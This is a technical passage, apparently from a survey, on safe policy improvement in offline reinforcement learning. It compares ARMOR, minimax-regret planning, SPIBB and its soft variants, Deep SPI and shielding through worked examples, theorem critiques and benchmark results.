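ATAC can guarantee improvement only over the policy that produced the log. Xie and colleagues call this weak policy improvement, as opposed to strong policy improvement, which is guaranteed over any baseline the operator chooses. Their method, ARMOR, achieves the strong version in theory by learning a model of the system that can predict what the baseline would do in states missing from the log.

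ARMOR's uncertainty set contains every candidate model whose fit to the log is within α of the best candidate's. If the number of candidates, M, is finite and one of them is the true model, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline with probability 1−δ whenever α is at least c · log(M/δ), where c is a constant. A larger α widens the set and makes the policy more cautious without making it less safe. The theorem doesn't give a value for c, so an operator can't use it to calculate the smallest safe α.

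The set appears only indirectly in the software of Bhardwaj and colleagues. They first train one neural network model on the log for 100,000 steps. They then train the model, the critics and the policy together for a million steps, each of which has four parts:

1. Take a batch of states and actions, some from the log and some that the model generated earlier, and use the model to predict the next states and rewards.
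2. Adjust the model and two critics to reduce the policy's predicted advantage over the baseline. Penalties discourage values that are inconsistent with the model and models that fit the log badly.
3. Adjust the policy, with a learning rate 1,000 times lower, to increase the same advantage.
4. Run both the policy and the baseline in the current model to generate more states for later batches.

The penalties replace the strict limit α, and gradient steps replace the exact search for the worst model. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the safety property fails if the adversary is too weak, and their software can't certify that the adversary was strong enough.

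The ARMOR experiments tested safety on 14 D4RL datasets, using a baseline trained to imitate an expert. The logs came from other policies, so the baseline often took actions that the data didn't cover. ARMOR's policy was no worse than the baseline on all 14 datasets and clearly better on 5. But "no worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, a criterion that becomes easier to pass as the results get noisier. ARMOR's policy also added a correction to the baseline's action, so a correction of zero reproduced the baseline exactly. This design probably made safety easier to achieve, however strong the adversary was.

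Most of ARMOR's performance on some of the robot-hand tasks also came from the baseline. Without the expert baseline, ARMOR scored 1.9 or less on the hammering datasets from human demonstrations and their imitations, and about 0 on the tasks of moving an object to a target. It did far better with the baseline, but an operator who already had that baseline would gain little from a method that only matched it.

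### Related algorithms from 2025 and 2026

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* can derive an exact rule because treating one person doesn't affect which person comes next. The worst-case comparison with the baseline therefore splits into a separate comparison for each type of person. The operator can solve these one at a time, which is impossible when an action determines the next state.

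Work on longer problems often optimises a different quantity. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) trains several models on the same logged data and, for each state and action, uses the one that predicts the lowest value. The models tend to disagree where data are scarce, which makes the policy cautious there. The method maximises the worst-case return rather than the worst-case improvement over a baseline.

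*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) compares two policies using a robust version of the performance difference lemma, but it evaluates each policy under the model that is worst for that policy, so an increase in this measure doesn't imply safety. In the earlier two-action example with e = 0.2, switching from the baseline to action 1 raises the worst-case return by 0.47 but lowers the real return by the same amount.

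Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, keep each new policy close to the previous one and improve it in several small steps. They prove a lower bound on the total improvement. The bound grows with the distance moved at each step and falls with any optimisation error and with twice the critic's largest error, ε, on the policies along the way. It guarantees a better real return only if the critic estimates that return and ε has a known limit. They don't assume that ε is small for a trained network.

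In experiments on nine simulated walking and running tasks, four small steps were more reliable than one large step. When the total change allowed in the policy exceeded the best setting for a single step, one step gave an average score below 20 in 54% of the combinations of task and setting, compared with 25% for four steps.

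## What changes when regret is measured against the best possible policy?

An operator who is starting to trade with a new battery may have no old rule worth comparing a new one with. Minimax regret replaces the baseline with the best policy for each model:

min_π max_{ξ∈Ξ} [ max_π′ ρ(π′, ξ) − ρ(π, ξ) ]

The bracketed term is the regret of π under ξ, which is the return the operator loses by not knowing that ξ is the true model. The baseline was one fixed policy, but here the comparison policy π′ changes with the model.

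If the true model is in the set, a policy's largest regret is an upper limit on its performance loss. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) notes that, whatever the true rewards are, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than the minimax regret. A policy's largest regret also limits its shortfall against any baseline, because no baseline beats the best policy. A largest regret of 2 therefore guarantees safety with a tolerance ζ of 2, and only a largest regret of zero guarantees exact safety.

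### Three criteria that choose three policies

Suppose the set contains two models and the operator must choose one of four policies without mixing them.

| Policy | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 | Lowest return | Largest regret | Worst-case improvement on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| S | 5 | 5 | **5** | 13 | −5 |
| R | 18 | 3 | 3 | **2** | −1 |
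| T | 12 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | **0.5** |

The best available return is 18 under model 1 and 5 under model 2, and a policy's regret under each model is how far its return falls below that figure. Worst-case planning selects S, minimax regret selects R, and robust baseline regret selects T. The three criteria differ only in what they subtract from the return before looking for the worst model. Worst-case planning subtracts nothing, minimax regret subtracts the best return under that model, and robust baseline regret subtracts the baseline's return.

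If model 2 is true, R returns 3 and the baseline returns 4, so minimax regret alone does not guarantee safe policy improvement. Drawing R with probability 0.73 and T otherwise lowers the largest regret to 1.6, but this mixture returns 3.4 under model 2, which is still less than the baseline.

### With a trusted baseline and without one

Supporters of minimax regret see it as a remedy for the caution of worst-case planning. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, objects that worst-case planning may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in one very unlikely case. In the table, choosing S over R gains 2 under model 2 and loses 13 under model 1. The worst-case choice can also depend on luck that no policy affects. If every policy earned 10 more under model 2, the worst-case choice would switch from S to R, even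 though the differences between the policies would be unchanged. The choice under either regret criterion would stay the same. Still, an operator who must cover fixed costs of 5 has a good reason to prefer S.

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) recommends minimax regret for fields such as medicine, where regulators must examine a policy before anyone uses it and a large avoidable loss would be unacceptable. The criterion needs no existing policy, so it suits a system nobody has run before. The largest regret also shows how much the operator could gain by learning the true model. If this regret is small, collecting more data before deployment has little value.

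Petrik and colleagues' criterion suits an operator who has a trusted baseline, has to justify replacing it, and would rather miss a possible gain than do worse than the baseline. If model 1 is true, choosing T over R gives a return of 12 instead of 18.

Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding a policy can change the operator's choice even if the operator rejects the new policy. Suppose a fifth policy returns 0 under model 1 and 20 under model 2. The best return under model 2 rises to 20, so the largest regret becomes 17 for R and 15 for S. The new policy's largest regret is 18, so the operator now chooses S. In an MDP, adding one action to the model can have this effect. The choices under the other two criteria do not change, because neither criterion compares a policy with the best alternative.

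### Why this regret is hard to compute

Researchers first applied minimax regret to MDPs with known transitions and uncertain rewards. The battery problem would fit this description if the operator knew how prices move but not how much each trade wears down the battery. According to Oh and Kim, Xu and Mannor showed in 2009 that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard even when the transitions are known.

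With known transitions, a policy has the same occupancy under every model, so its return is a sum of uncertain rewards with fixed weights. For any two policies, linear programming (a standard method for linear objectives and limits) quickly finds the allowed rewards under which their returns differ most. Comparing a policy with every possible rival is harder, because 25 states with 4 actions each give about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies. Only the nondominated policies matter, those optimal for at least one allowed reward function. Xu and Mannor's linear programme finds the best mixture of these policies, but it needs a set of constraints for each one.

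Oh and Kim found a faster way to list the nondominated policies. Each of these policies is optimal in one region of the space of reward functions, so their algorithm starts in one region and crosses its boundaries to find the policies that are optimal in neighbouring regions. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, more slowly than an earlier method's, but that number can still be enormous.

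Uncertain transitions make the problem harder because each policy's occupancy then also changes with the model. The joint comparison with the baseline was hard because nature had to choose one model for two Markov chains. The same difficulty arises here even when the comparison policy is fixed, and nature now chooses that policy as well.

*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) uses sampling to extend minimax regret beyond uncertain rewards. It replaces the full uncertainty set with a finite list of sampled models. Each sample is a complete model, so the list preserves any dependence between states. A policy's regret in each model is then easy to compute by solving the model and subtracting the policy's value from the optimal value. The regret is correct for the sampled models, but the true model may not be among them.

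Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that searching for the best policy is still NP-hard for deterministic policies without memory. Like Petrik and colleagues, they start from Boolean satisfiability, but they create one model for each clause of the formula. The policy goes through the variables in order, setting each to true or false, and receives a reward of 1 as soon as a choice satisfies the model's clause. Any single clause can be satisfied, so the best return is 1 in every model. A single policy with zero regret exists only if one assignment satisfies all the clauses. The printed proof does not account for discounting, which would make a later success worth less than an earlier one, but larger rewards for later successes fix this.

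Rigter and colleagues describe and test an exact method and an approximation, both from Ahmed and colleagues. The exact method is a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP), a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. It finds the best deterministic policy without memory but is slow on large problems. The approximation, cumulative expected myopic regret (CEMR), compares each action's immediate cost with the lowest immediate cost available in the same state, then adds up the differences over the run. This would be badly misleading for the battery, because buying electricity always costs more at that moment than doing nothing, so a policy that leaves an empty battery empty forever has a CEMR of zero.

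### A Bellman equation for regret

Rigter and colleagues fix this by looking beyond the immediate cost. They study problems where an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. Let V*(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from s. The gap of an action is the extra cost of taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

gap(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) − V*(s)

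The regret of a policy then satisfies

reg(s, π) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ gap(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) reg(s′, π) ]

with zero regret at the goal. Suppose the optimal cost from the start is 10. The policy pays 3 to reach a state with an optimal cost of 9, so the first gap is 3 + 9 − 10 = 2. It then pays 5 to reach a state with an optimal cost of 6, for a gap of 5 + 6 − 9 = 2. If it acts optimally from there, it pays 14 in total, which is the optimal 10 plus the two gaps. The intermediate optimal costs cancel, and the same cancellation proves the equation in general. The equation is a version of the performance difference lemma, with the optimal policy as the reference.

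To plan, Rigter and colleagues first solve every sampled model to obtain its V*. They then run a recursion like the robust Bellman equation. In each state, it selects the action with the lowest worst-case regret, where the worst case is the sampled model that maximizes the gap plus the later regret.

The 2020 text wrongly claims that this recursion is exact when the uncertainties are independent, meaning that the set is (s, a)-rectangular. Rigter marks the claim as incorrect in his thesis and describes the method as an approximation. He and his colleagues added a corrigendum to the paper in February 2023.

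A small example shows how the recursion can fail. An agent first chooses between stopping, which costs either 0.5 or 1.3, and continuing, which costs 0. If it continues, it chooses between a safe action that costs 1 and a risky one that costs either 0 or 2. The two uncertain costs are independent. Continuing and taking the safe action always costs 1 in total, so the regret is at most 1. If stopping costs 1.3 and the risky action costs 0, stopping has a regret of 1.3.

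The recursion nevertheless selects stopping. For the first step, nature sets the cost of stopping to 0.5 and the cost of the risky action to 2, so continuing is a mistake with a gap of 0.5. For the second step, nature sets the cost of the risky action to 0, so the safe action is a mistake with a gap of 1. The total of 1.5 exceeds 1.3, but no single model contains both mistakes. The gaps are not independent even though the costs are, because V* at the start depends on later costs.

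The recursion still gives an upper bound on a policy's regret over the sampled models, because nature could choose the same model at every step. This bound can overstate the regret.

### Committing for several steps when uncertainties are coupled

Coupled uncertainties make the overestimate worse. If an underwater vehicle sets off at an unknown hour, one forecast of the currents applies everywhere, but the recursion can apply the morning forecast in one place and the evening forecast in the next. Rigter and colleagues bound the resulting error, but the bound is loose. With an expected 20 steps to the goal, a cost of at most 1 per step and an L1 distance of 0.1 between models, the bound is 40 even if the models agree on all immediate and optimal costs, while the regret itself can't exceed 20.

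Their remedy uses options, which are small policies that the agent follows for a fixed number of steps n. Nature must keep one model for the whole option. At n = 1, this is the original recursion. As n grows, nature has fewer chances to switch models, and the result approaches true minimax regret. Going from one step to two or three can't raise the calculated bound. Longer options take more computing time, because the method solves a MILP for each state in each pass, and the size of the MILP grows exponentially with n.

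They tested options of up to three steps on three kinds of problem, each with many random instances:

- In the medical problem, a doctor chooses among three treatments over seven days, and 15 sampled models represent patients who respond differently.
- In the rescue problem, an agent crosses a grid without knowing exactly where the swamps and obstacles are. There are again 15 models.
- In the glider problem, an underwater glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea, with 12 models built from real hourly forecasts of the currents.

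The table gives each method's largest regret as a fraction of the largest regret any tested method had on the same instance. The figures are averages for deterministic options.

| Problem | Regret recursion, n = 1 | Regret recursion, n = 3 | CEMR, n = 1 | CEMR, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Rescue | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Glider | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

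Longer options helped most in the rescue problem, where they roughly halved the score. On the medical problem, lengthening the options from one step to three raised the average computing time from 5 seconds to 78. Ahmed and colleagues' exact MILP found no solution to that problem within the 600-second limit. It did well on the other two problems, but the regret recursion with longer options did better. Rigter and colleagues attribute this to memory, because their options can act differently at different time steps, while the MILP is limited to policies that depend only on the state.

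They also evaluated the policies on 100 new models per instance, and the four columns kept the same order in all three problems. However, the new rescue and medical models came from the same random generator as the old ones, and the new glider models were blends of the same forecasts with slight noise. The test therefore shows that a short list of samples can represent a known range of models, but not what happens when the real system lies outside that range.

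### Preparing a few policies in advance

A single policy has to compromise between models. Lutz and colleagues consider cases where the operator learns the true model shortly before acting but can't prepare a policy for every possible model. A rescue team, for instance, may survey the site before it starts, but it has to train for its plans before the survey. In medicine, each treatment protocol may need its own clinical validation.

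The operator prepares k policies in advance. Once the true model is known, the operator deploys whichever of them has the lowest regret under it. The aim is to choose the set that minimises the largest remaining regret:

min_{π₁,…,π_k} max_{ξ∈Ξ} min_i [ max_π′ ρ(π′, ξ) − ρ(π_i, ξ) ]

In the example with four policies, preparing R and S removes all regret, because R is the best policy under model 1 and S is the best under model 2.

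Lutz and colleagues' algorithm, KAPS, divides the list of models into k groups and finds one policy for each group. It uses branch and bound, a search that discards sets of solutions after proving that none beats the best solution so far. For a partly specified policy, KAPS finds the best completion for each model separately. A single completion shared by all the models can't do better, so the largest regret that remains is a lower limit on the shared policy's maximum regret. For groups, the algorithm relies on the fact that adding a model to a group never lowers the group's minimax regret.

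For a finite list of models, KAPS returns an optimal set of k deterministic, memoryless policies if it runs without a time limit. Lutz and colleagues exclude memory because a policy that remembered its observations could work out the true model during the run and change its behaviour, so a single policy could act as several. The regret guarantee also requires that the true model is on the list and that the operator identifies it correctly, and the experiments assume both.

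Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most on every benchmark. In the smallest version of Frozen Lake, a grid game on slippery ice with seven possible layouts of holes, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The best single policy had a regret of 1.00 in its worst layout, so it almost never reached the goal there, although another policy almost always would. Two policies removed the regret completely, as they did in a power management problem with six models. On the other benchmarks, adding more policies reduced regret further, but by smaller amounts. On a maintenance problem with k = 2, KAPS proved its answers optimal within about 100 seconds, with up to 501 states in one test and up to 100 models in another.

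When k = 1, the task is ordinary minimax regret, so Lutz and colleagues could compare KAPS with earlier methods. With five minutes per problem, KAPS had the lowest regret, including ties, on 11 of 13 problems and was within 0.01 of the MILP on the other two. It proved optimality on nine problems, while the MILP did so on three. On a rescue problem with 12 models, KAPS had a regret of 0.34, compared with 0.57 for the three-step method of Rigter and colleagues. Taking the optimal policy of each model and keeping the one with the lowest maximum regret gave 0.49. All methods were restricted to policies that depend only on the state, which removed the memory that Rigter and colleagues had found so useful.

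A small set can also restore safety if the operator includes the baseline among the k policies, which KAPS does not require. The best policy in the set is then at least as good as the baseline, whichever model is true. In the example, preparing the baseline and R gives a return of 18 under model 1 and 4 under model 2, and the largest regret is 1. But if the operator mistakes model 2 for model 1 and deploys R, the return is 3 instead of the baseline's 4.

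## Does copying the baseline where data are thin keep the guarantee?

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) replaces the search over models with a rule about counts. If the log contains enough records of an action in a state, the new policy may change how often it takes that action there. Otherwise, it takes the action as often as the baseline did. Laroche and colleagues designed the method for randomised baselines, which leave records of several actions in each state.

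### The rule in one state

The main version is called Π_b-SPIBB, after Π_b, the set of policies that obey the copying rule. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state of the log.
2. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ records, where N∧ is a threshold that the operator chooses.
3. Copy the baseline's probability for every marked action.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
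5. Recalculate the values for the new policy in the estimated model, then return to step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions. The table adds the counts that 40 visits would give on average. With N∧ = 10, actions 1 and 4 are marked.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Optimal in the model | Π_b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
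| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose every action ends the run, so its value doesn't depend on later choices. The estimated returns are 2.6 for the baseline, 3.0 for Π_b-SPIBB and 4 for the model's optimal policy. But action 4 has only eight records, so its estimated value may be too high by chance. If its true value is 0, the model's optimal policy returns 0, the baseline 1.8 and Π_b-SPIBB 2.2. SPIBB's gain over the baseline is 0.4 in both cases, because both policies take action 4 equally often and its value cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. Comparing two policies under the same model removes shared uncertainty in the same way, but SPIBB does it without searching for the worst model.

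SPIBB also copies the baseline's zero probabilities, so if the baseline never takes an action and the log rarely contains it, the new policy never takes it either. If a deterministic baseline produced the whole log, SPIBB therefore returns that baseline.

### What the theorem promises

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

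ζ = 4V_max/(1−γ) · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π_SPIBB, P̂) − ρ(π_B, P̂) ]

V_max bounds the absolute value of any return and is at most R_max/(1−γ). The first term allows for errors in the model, and the bracket is the improvement the model predicts. If the predicted improvement is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

The first term resembles the bound for the simulator's optimal policy, but that bound depends on the largest error anywhere, which was 2 in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. In SPIBB's bound, the operator's threshold replaces the smallest count in the log. A higher threshold makes the first term smaller but allows fewer changes to the baseline. SPIBB returns the baseline if the threshold exceeds every count, and the model's optimal policy if the threshold is zero.

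The bound ignores the errors of marked actions, even though the new policy still takes them, because the proof treats an unmarked action and any marked actions that follow it as one long action. The long action ends when the policy next takes an unmarked action. Every record of an unmarked action in the log begins a long action, and the baseline chose the marked actions that followed. The log therefore contains at least N∧ examples of what happens after each unmarked action, including the effects of the marked ones, and the proof bounds the error of each long action as usual.

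This argument requires the baseline to have produced the log, and the bound it gives is loose. In a small grid problem where every return lies between 0 and 1, the first term of ζ is about 128 for N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05. The experiments below therefore test whether the copying rule works, not whether the guarantee is useful.

### The benchmark

The grid has 25 cells, and the agent must travel from one corner to the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, backwards 5% and to each side 10%. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.95, the randomised baseline has a return of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, and trained a policy on each dataset with every method. They reported the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

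The model's optimal policy beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very poor, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset may contain only one or two records of them. If those records happen to show good outcomes, the model's estimate of the action's value is too high, and the policy may choose the action because of that error.

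The robust method did even worse. Its policies often stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had many records and the reward was reliably zero, and avoided the goal because the transitions near it were uncertain. The reward-adjusted method subtracts a penalty κ/√N(s, a) from each reward, and the theory requires a κ of about 100. In the experiments, this method behaved like the robust one when κ was 0.004 or more, and like the model's optimal policy when κ was 0.002 or less. At κ = 0.003 it had one of the best means, but with small datasets some of its policies were far worse than the baseline.

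Petrik and colleagues' acceptance test would have prevented these failures by rejecting every robust and reward-adjusted policy. The robust method fell back on the baseline for every dataset below 50,000 trajectories. With the test, both methods would have been safe but never improved on the baseline, so Laroche and colleagues reported their results without it. The benchmark therefore compares SPIBB with versions of these methods that have no guarantees. This is fair, because SPIBB has no useful guarantee at these thresholds either, but the comparison only shows how the methods behave in practice.

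The fourth competitor, high-confidence policy improvement, uses importance sampling, which estimates a policy's return by reweighting logged trajectories. It was nearly safe in the worst 1% of runs, but only slightly better than the model's optimal policy on large datasets. It performed best when it required only 10% confidence. Π_b-SPIBB came close to the best mean, and its average over the worst 1% of runs fell slightly below the baseline only with a low threshold and 10 trajectories.

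A second benchmark drew a new random problem for each run, with 50 states according to the main text and 25 according to the appendix. The baselines' returns ranged from 10% to 90% of the way from a random policy's return to the optimal one. The poorest baselines were easy to beat, and with them the model's optimal policy and the reward-adjusted method did best, even on safety, while SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets. With the best baselines, Laroche and colleagues judged only the SPIBB methods safe in the worst 1% of runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the baseline's return and 1 is the optimal return, which exaggerates small losses when the baseline is already good. With a 90% baseline, a policy that scores −0.5 is still 85% of the way from random to optimal.

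Laroche and colleagues also repeated the grid test with logs from a policy that chose actions at random, so the theorem no longer applied. SPIBB still clearly outperformed its competitors, but it wasn't completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories and a threshold of 10 or less.

### A variant without a proof

Π_b-SPIBB keeps taking a marked action even when its estimated value is low. The variant Π_≤b-SPIBB can lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it. In the four-action state, it drops action 1 and gives action 3 a probability of 0.8, which increases the estimated return from 3.0 to 3.2.

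The theorem does not cover this variant, because the value of action 1 no longer cancels. Suppose the four records of action 1 happened to understate its true value, which is 10. The baseline then returns 3.5 and the variant 3.2.

The variant still did better than Π_b-SPIBB in most tests, on both the mean and the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, whose usual actions tend to be better than average. An action that a competent policy seldom takes is probably bad, so dropping it is usually right. In the grid test with random logs, an action's count no longer indicated how good it was, and Π_b-SPIBB did slightly better.

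Counting records is useless when the state is continuous, because the log almost never contains the same state twice. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues instead counted nearby records, giving less weight to those farther from the current state. No theorem covers these approximate counts. The researchers combined them with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and trained it on 20 logs, 15 times each. The network's policies were worse than the baseline on average without the copying rule, but better with it at any threshold of 1 or more. At thresholds of 8 or more, the worst 10% of runs were also better than the baseline.

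### Replacing the threshold with a budget

SPIBB treats an action with nine records very differently from one with ten. To avoid this, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, allow the new policy to change every probability but limit the total change. In each state, the policy must satisfy

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_B(a | s)| ≤ ε

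Changing an action's probability uses more of the budget ε the more uncertain the action is. Π_b-SPIBB is the special case in which marked actions have an infinite error and all others have an error of ε/2.

In the four-action state, suppose the error is 1/√N, or 0.5, 0.25, 0.29 and 0.35 for actions 1 to 4, and the budget is 0.2. The best allocation first moves the whole 0.1 from action 1 to action 4, which uses 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.35) = 0.085 of the budget. The rest is enough to move 0.19 from action 2 to action 4. The new probabilities are 0, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.49, with an estimated return of 3.28. Under Π_b-SPIBB, action 4 could not have gained any probability. Nadjahi and colleagues find the best allocation with linear programming, or approximate it with a faster method that repeatedly moves probability from the worst action to the one with the largest gain per unit of error.

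Soft-SPIBB has two safety theorems. The first requires the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline in every state, as measured by the baseline's estimated action values. The algorithms are sure to meet this condition only if they stop after one round of improvement. The second allows many rounds but assumes that errors don't grow too fast along a run. On average, the error of the next state-action pair must be at most κ times the error of the current one, for some κ below 1/γ.

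Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that this assumption fails in very simple problems. Suppose the only action in the starting state leads to one of two final states with equal probability. If the log contains 100 runs, the starting state has 100 records and each final state has about 50. Errors are proportional to 1/√N, so the error in the final states is √2 ≈ 1.41 times the error at the start. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05. If the logged runs split unevenly between the final states, the average error is even larger. With n equally likely final states the factor is at least √n, so for any discount factor above zero, some problem violates the assumption.

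Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on the benchmark's random problems. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied it for every state-action pair. The records of one action usually split over several next states and then over several actions. The counterexample invalidates the safety proof, but it doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB's policies are worse than the baseline.

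### The repaired algorithm

The first theorem also has a gap. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to action values calculated from the fitted model, which are not averages of independent samples. Scholl and colleagues replace each value with the average return that actually followed the action in the log. Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and also requires, in every round, that the new policy's choices in each state be at least as good as the baseline's according to these average returns.

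The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which writes the true improvement as a sum over the states that the new policy visits. Each visit contributes

Σ_a Q(s, a) · [π(a | s) − π_B(a | s)]

where Q is the baseline's true value for each action. If the average returns from the log replace Q, the added condition makes this sum at least zero. The replacement itself changes the sum by at most εG_max, because the budget limits the errors weighted by the changes in probability. G_max is the largest absolute return. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so with probability at least 1−δ the new policy is at most

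εG_max/(1−γ)

worse than the baseline.

The error function in this proof doesn't contain the factor 2^|S|, because it bounds an average return instead of a distribution over next states. With returns between −20 and 20 and γ = 0.95, a tolerance of 4 requires a budget of ε = 0.01. For 25 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records of each action, the error is still 0.13, so the new policy can move only about 0.04 of the probability from one action to another. The theorem also requires independent returns for each state-action pair, and returns from overlapping parts of one long log aren't independent.

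Scholl and colleagues compared the SPIBB family with methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions. They tested the methods on random problems and on Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. The Wet Chicken baseline steers for the middle of the river and acts at random 10% of the time, so the data include other actions too. They ran each method 10,000 times.

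The methods that lower values mostly had the highest means, while those that restrict the policy generally did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. Within the SPIBB family, the best results came from another variant without a proof, which counts only increases in probability against the budget. The repaired algorithm did slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB, and the two methods with a hard threshold came last. None of these scores came with a guarantee, because Scholl and colleagues chose the settings for performance and used δ = 1, which means zero confidence, for all the soft methods.

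### When the baseline or the state is not fully known

All these methods need the baseline's action probabilities. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2020), Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes estimate them from the log. In the four-action state, the log records action 1 in 4 of 40 visits, so its estimated probability is 0.1. They prove a guarantee against the true baseline, with an extra tolerance for errors in the estimate, and report that performance is only slightly worse than when the baseline is known. The estimate is least reliable in rarely visited states, where SPIBB copies the baseline most.

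The log may also lack part of the state. A battery's sensor may report its charge but not its wear, so the same reading can call for different actions. Simão, Suilen and Jansen address this in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023), where a POMDP is an MDP whose agent only partially observes the state. They assume that the baseline is a controller with a fixed number of memory states and that finite memory is enough for an optimal policy. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which lets SPIBB run on an ordinary MDP whose state combines observations and memory.

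### Small policy changes with a learned world model

*Deep SPI* (October 2025) uses the idea of staying close to the current policy in problems with image inputs. The agent learns online, collecting more data between updates, so the baseline is always its latest policy. One network compresses each image into an internal state, and a world model predicts the next internal state and the reward.

A limit on the ratio of new to old action probabilities replaces SPIBB's counts. If D is the largest such ratio, a sequence of t actions can be at most Dᵗ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. Discounting multiplies the weight of step t by γᵗ, so the total effect stays bounded only if D is below 1/γ. Under that condition, the new policy can't spend much of its time in states that the old policy rarely visited, where the world model is unreliable.

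Under this condition and some limits on how sharply the model's predictions can vary, the real improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the world model minus

ζ = T · (L_R/γ + K·L_P) · [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1−γ) ]

Under the old policy, T is the average episode length, and L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions. K limits how much predicted values can differ between nearby internal states. The agent can estimate the averages from its recent data, without records of every state and action.

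The tolerance grows quickly as D approaches 1/γ. Suppose γ = 0.95, episodes last 100 steps, the transitions are exact and the average reward error is 0.001. If no action's probability rises by more than 2%, ζ is 5.6. If the limit is 5% instead, ζ is 46, which is more than the largest possible difference between two returns when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Another theorem limits how often the network gives nearly the same internal state to situations with very different values. The team tested this in a small maze with two similar-looking cells, where moving up brings a large reward in one and a huge loss in the other. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that also discourages large policy changes, merged the two cells and ended with a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI, the team's algorithm, kept them separate and reached about 8.

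On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI had better overall scores than PPO and DeepMDP, an earlier method with similar prediction losses. These scores don't measure how often an update made the policy worse. Like PPO, DeepSPI penalises large ratios but doesn't forbid them. The team used default settings from CleanRL, a public code library. Its usual Atari values are a γ of 0.99 and a penalty that starts when a ratio exceeds 1.1. At that γ, the theorem needs every ratio to stay below about 1.01.

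The team also trained policies entirely on trajectories from the world model, which is the use the safety theorem describes. This version learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the comparison methods.

### Shielding the baseline before copying it

Copying an unsafe baseline preserves its unsafe actions. Galesloot and colleagues apply a shield to both the baseline and the new policy, removing actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. In each state, they divide the probability of the removed actions equally among the remaining ones. SPIBB then copies this shielded baseline wherever data are thin and never chooses a removed action.

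The shield computation puts an interval around each estimated transition probability and uses the worst values within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities and every state has at least one action that meets the risk threshold θ, every action the shield allows also meets it on the real system. The user must supply the unsafe states, the goal states and a list of the possible transitions.

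This list matters most when data are scarce. An interval extends √(log(2/δ_T)/(2N)) on either side of the estimate, where δ_T is the allowed failure probability for one transition. On a 64-cell ice grid with four actions, three possible next states for each, and an overall failure probability of 0.1, this distance is 0.49 for an action with 20 records. With three records it exceeds 1, so the data rule out almost nothing. If no action meets the threshold, the method keeps the actions with the lowest estimated risk, and the guarantee no longer applies to that state.

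Even so, shielding helped most with small datasets. Over 1,000 runs per setting, it generally improved both the mean and the worst-1% average, though with large datasets the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well. The largest gain was in a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, where the ten worst runs with the shield had a higher average than all runs without it, at every dataset size. Only the shielded methods were given the unsafe states and the possible transitions, which probably explains some of the gain.

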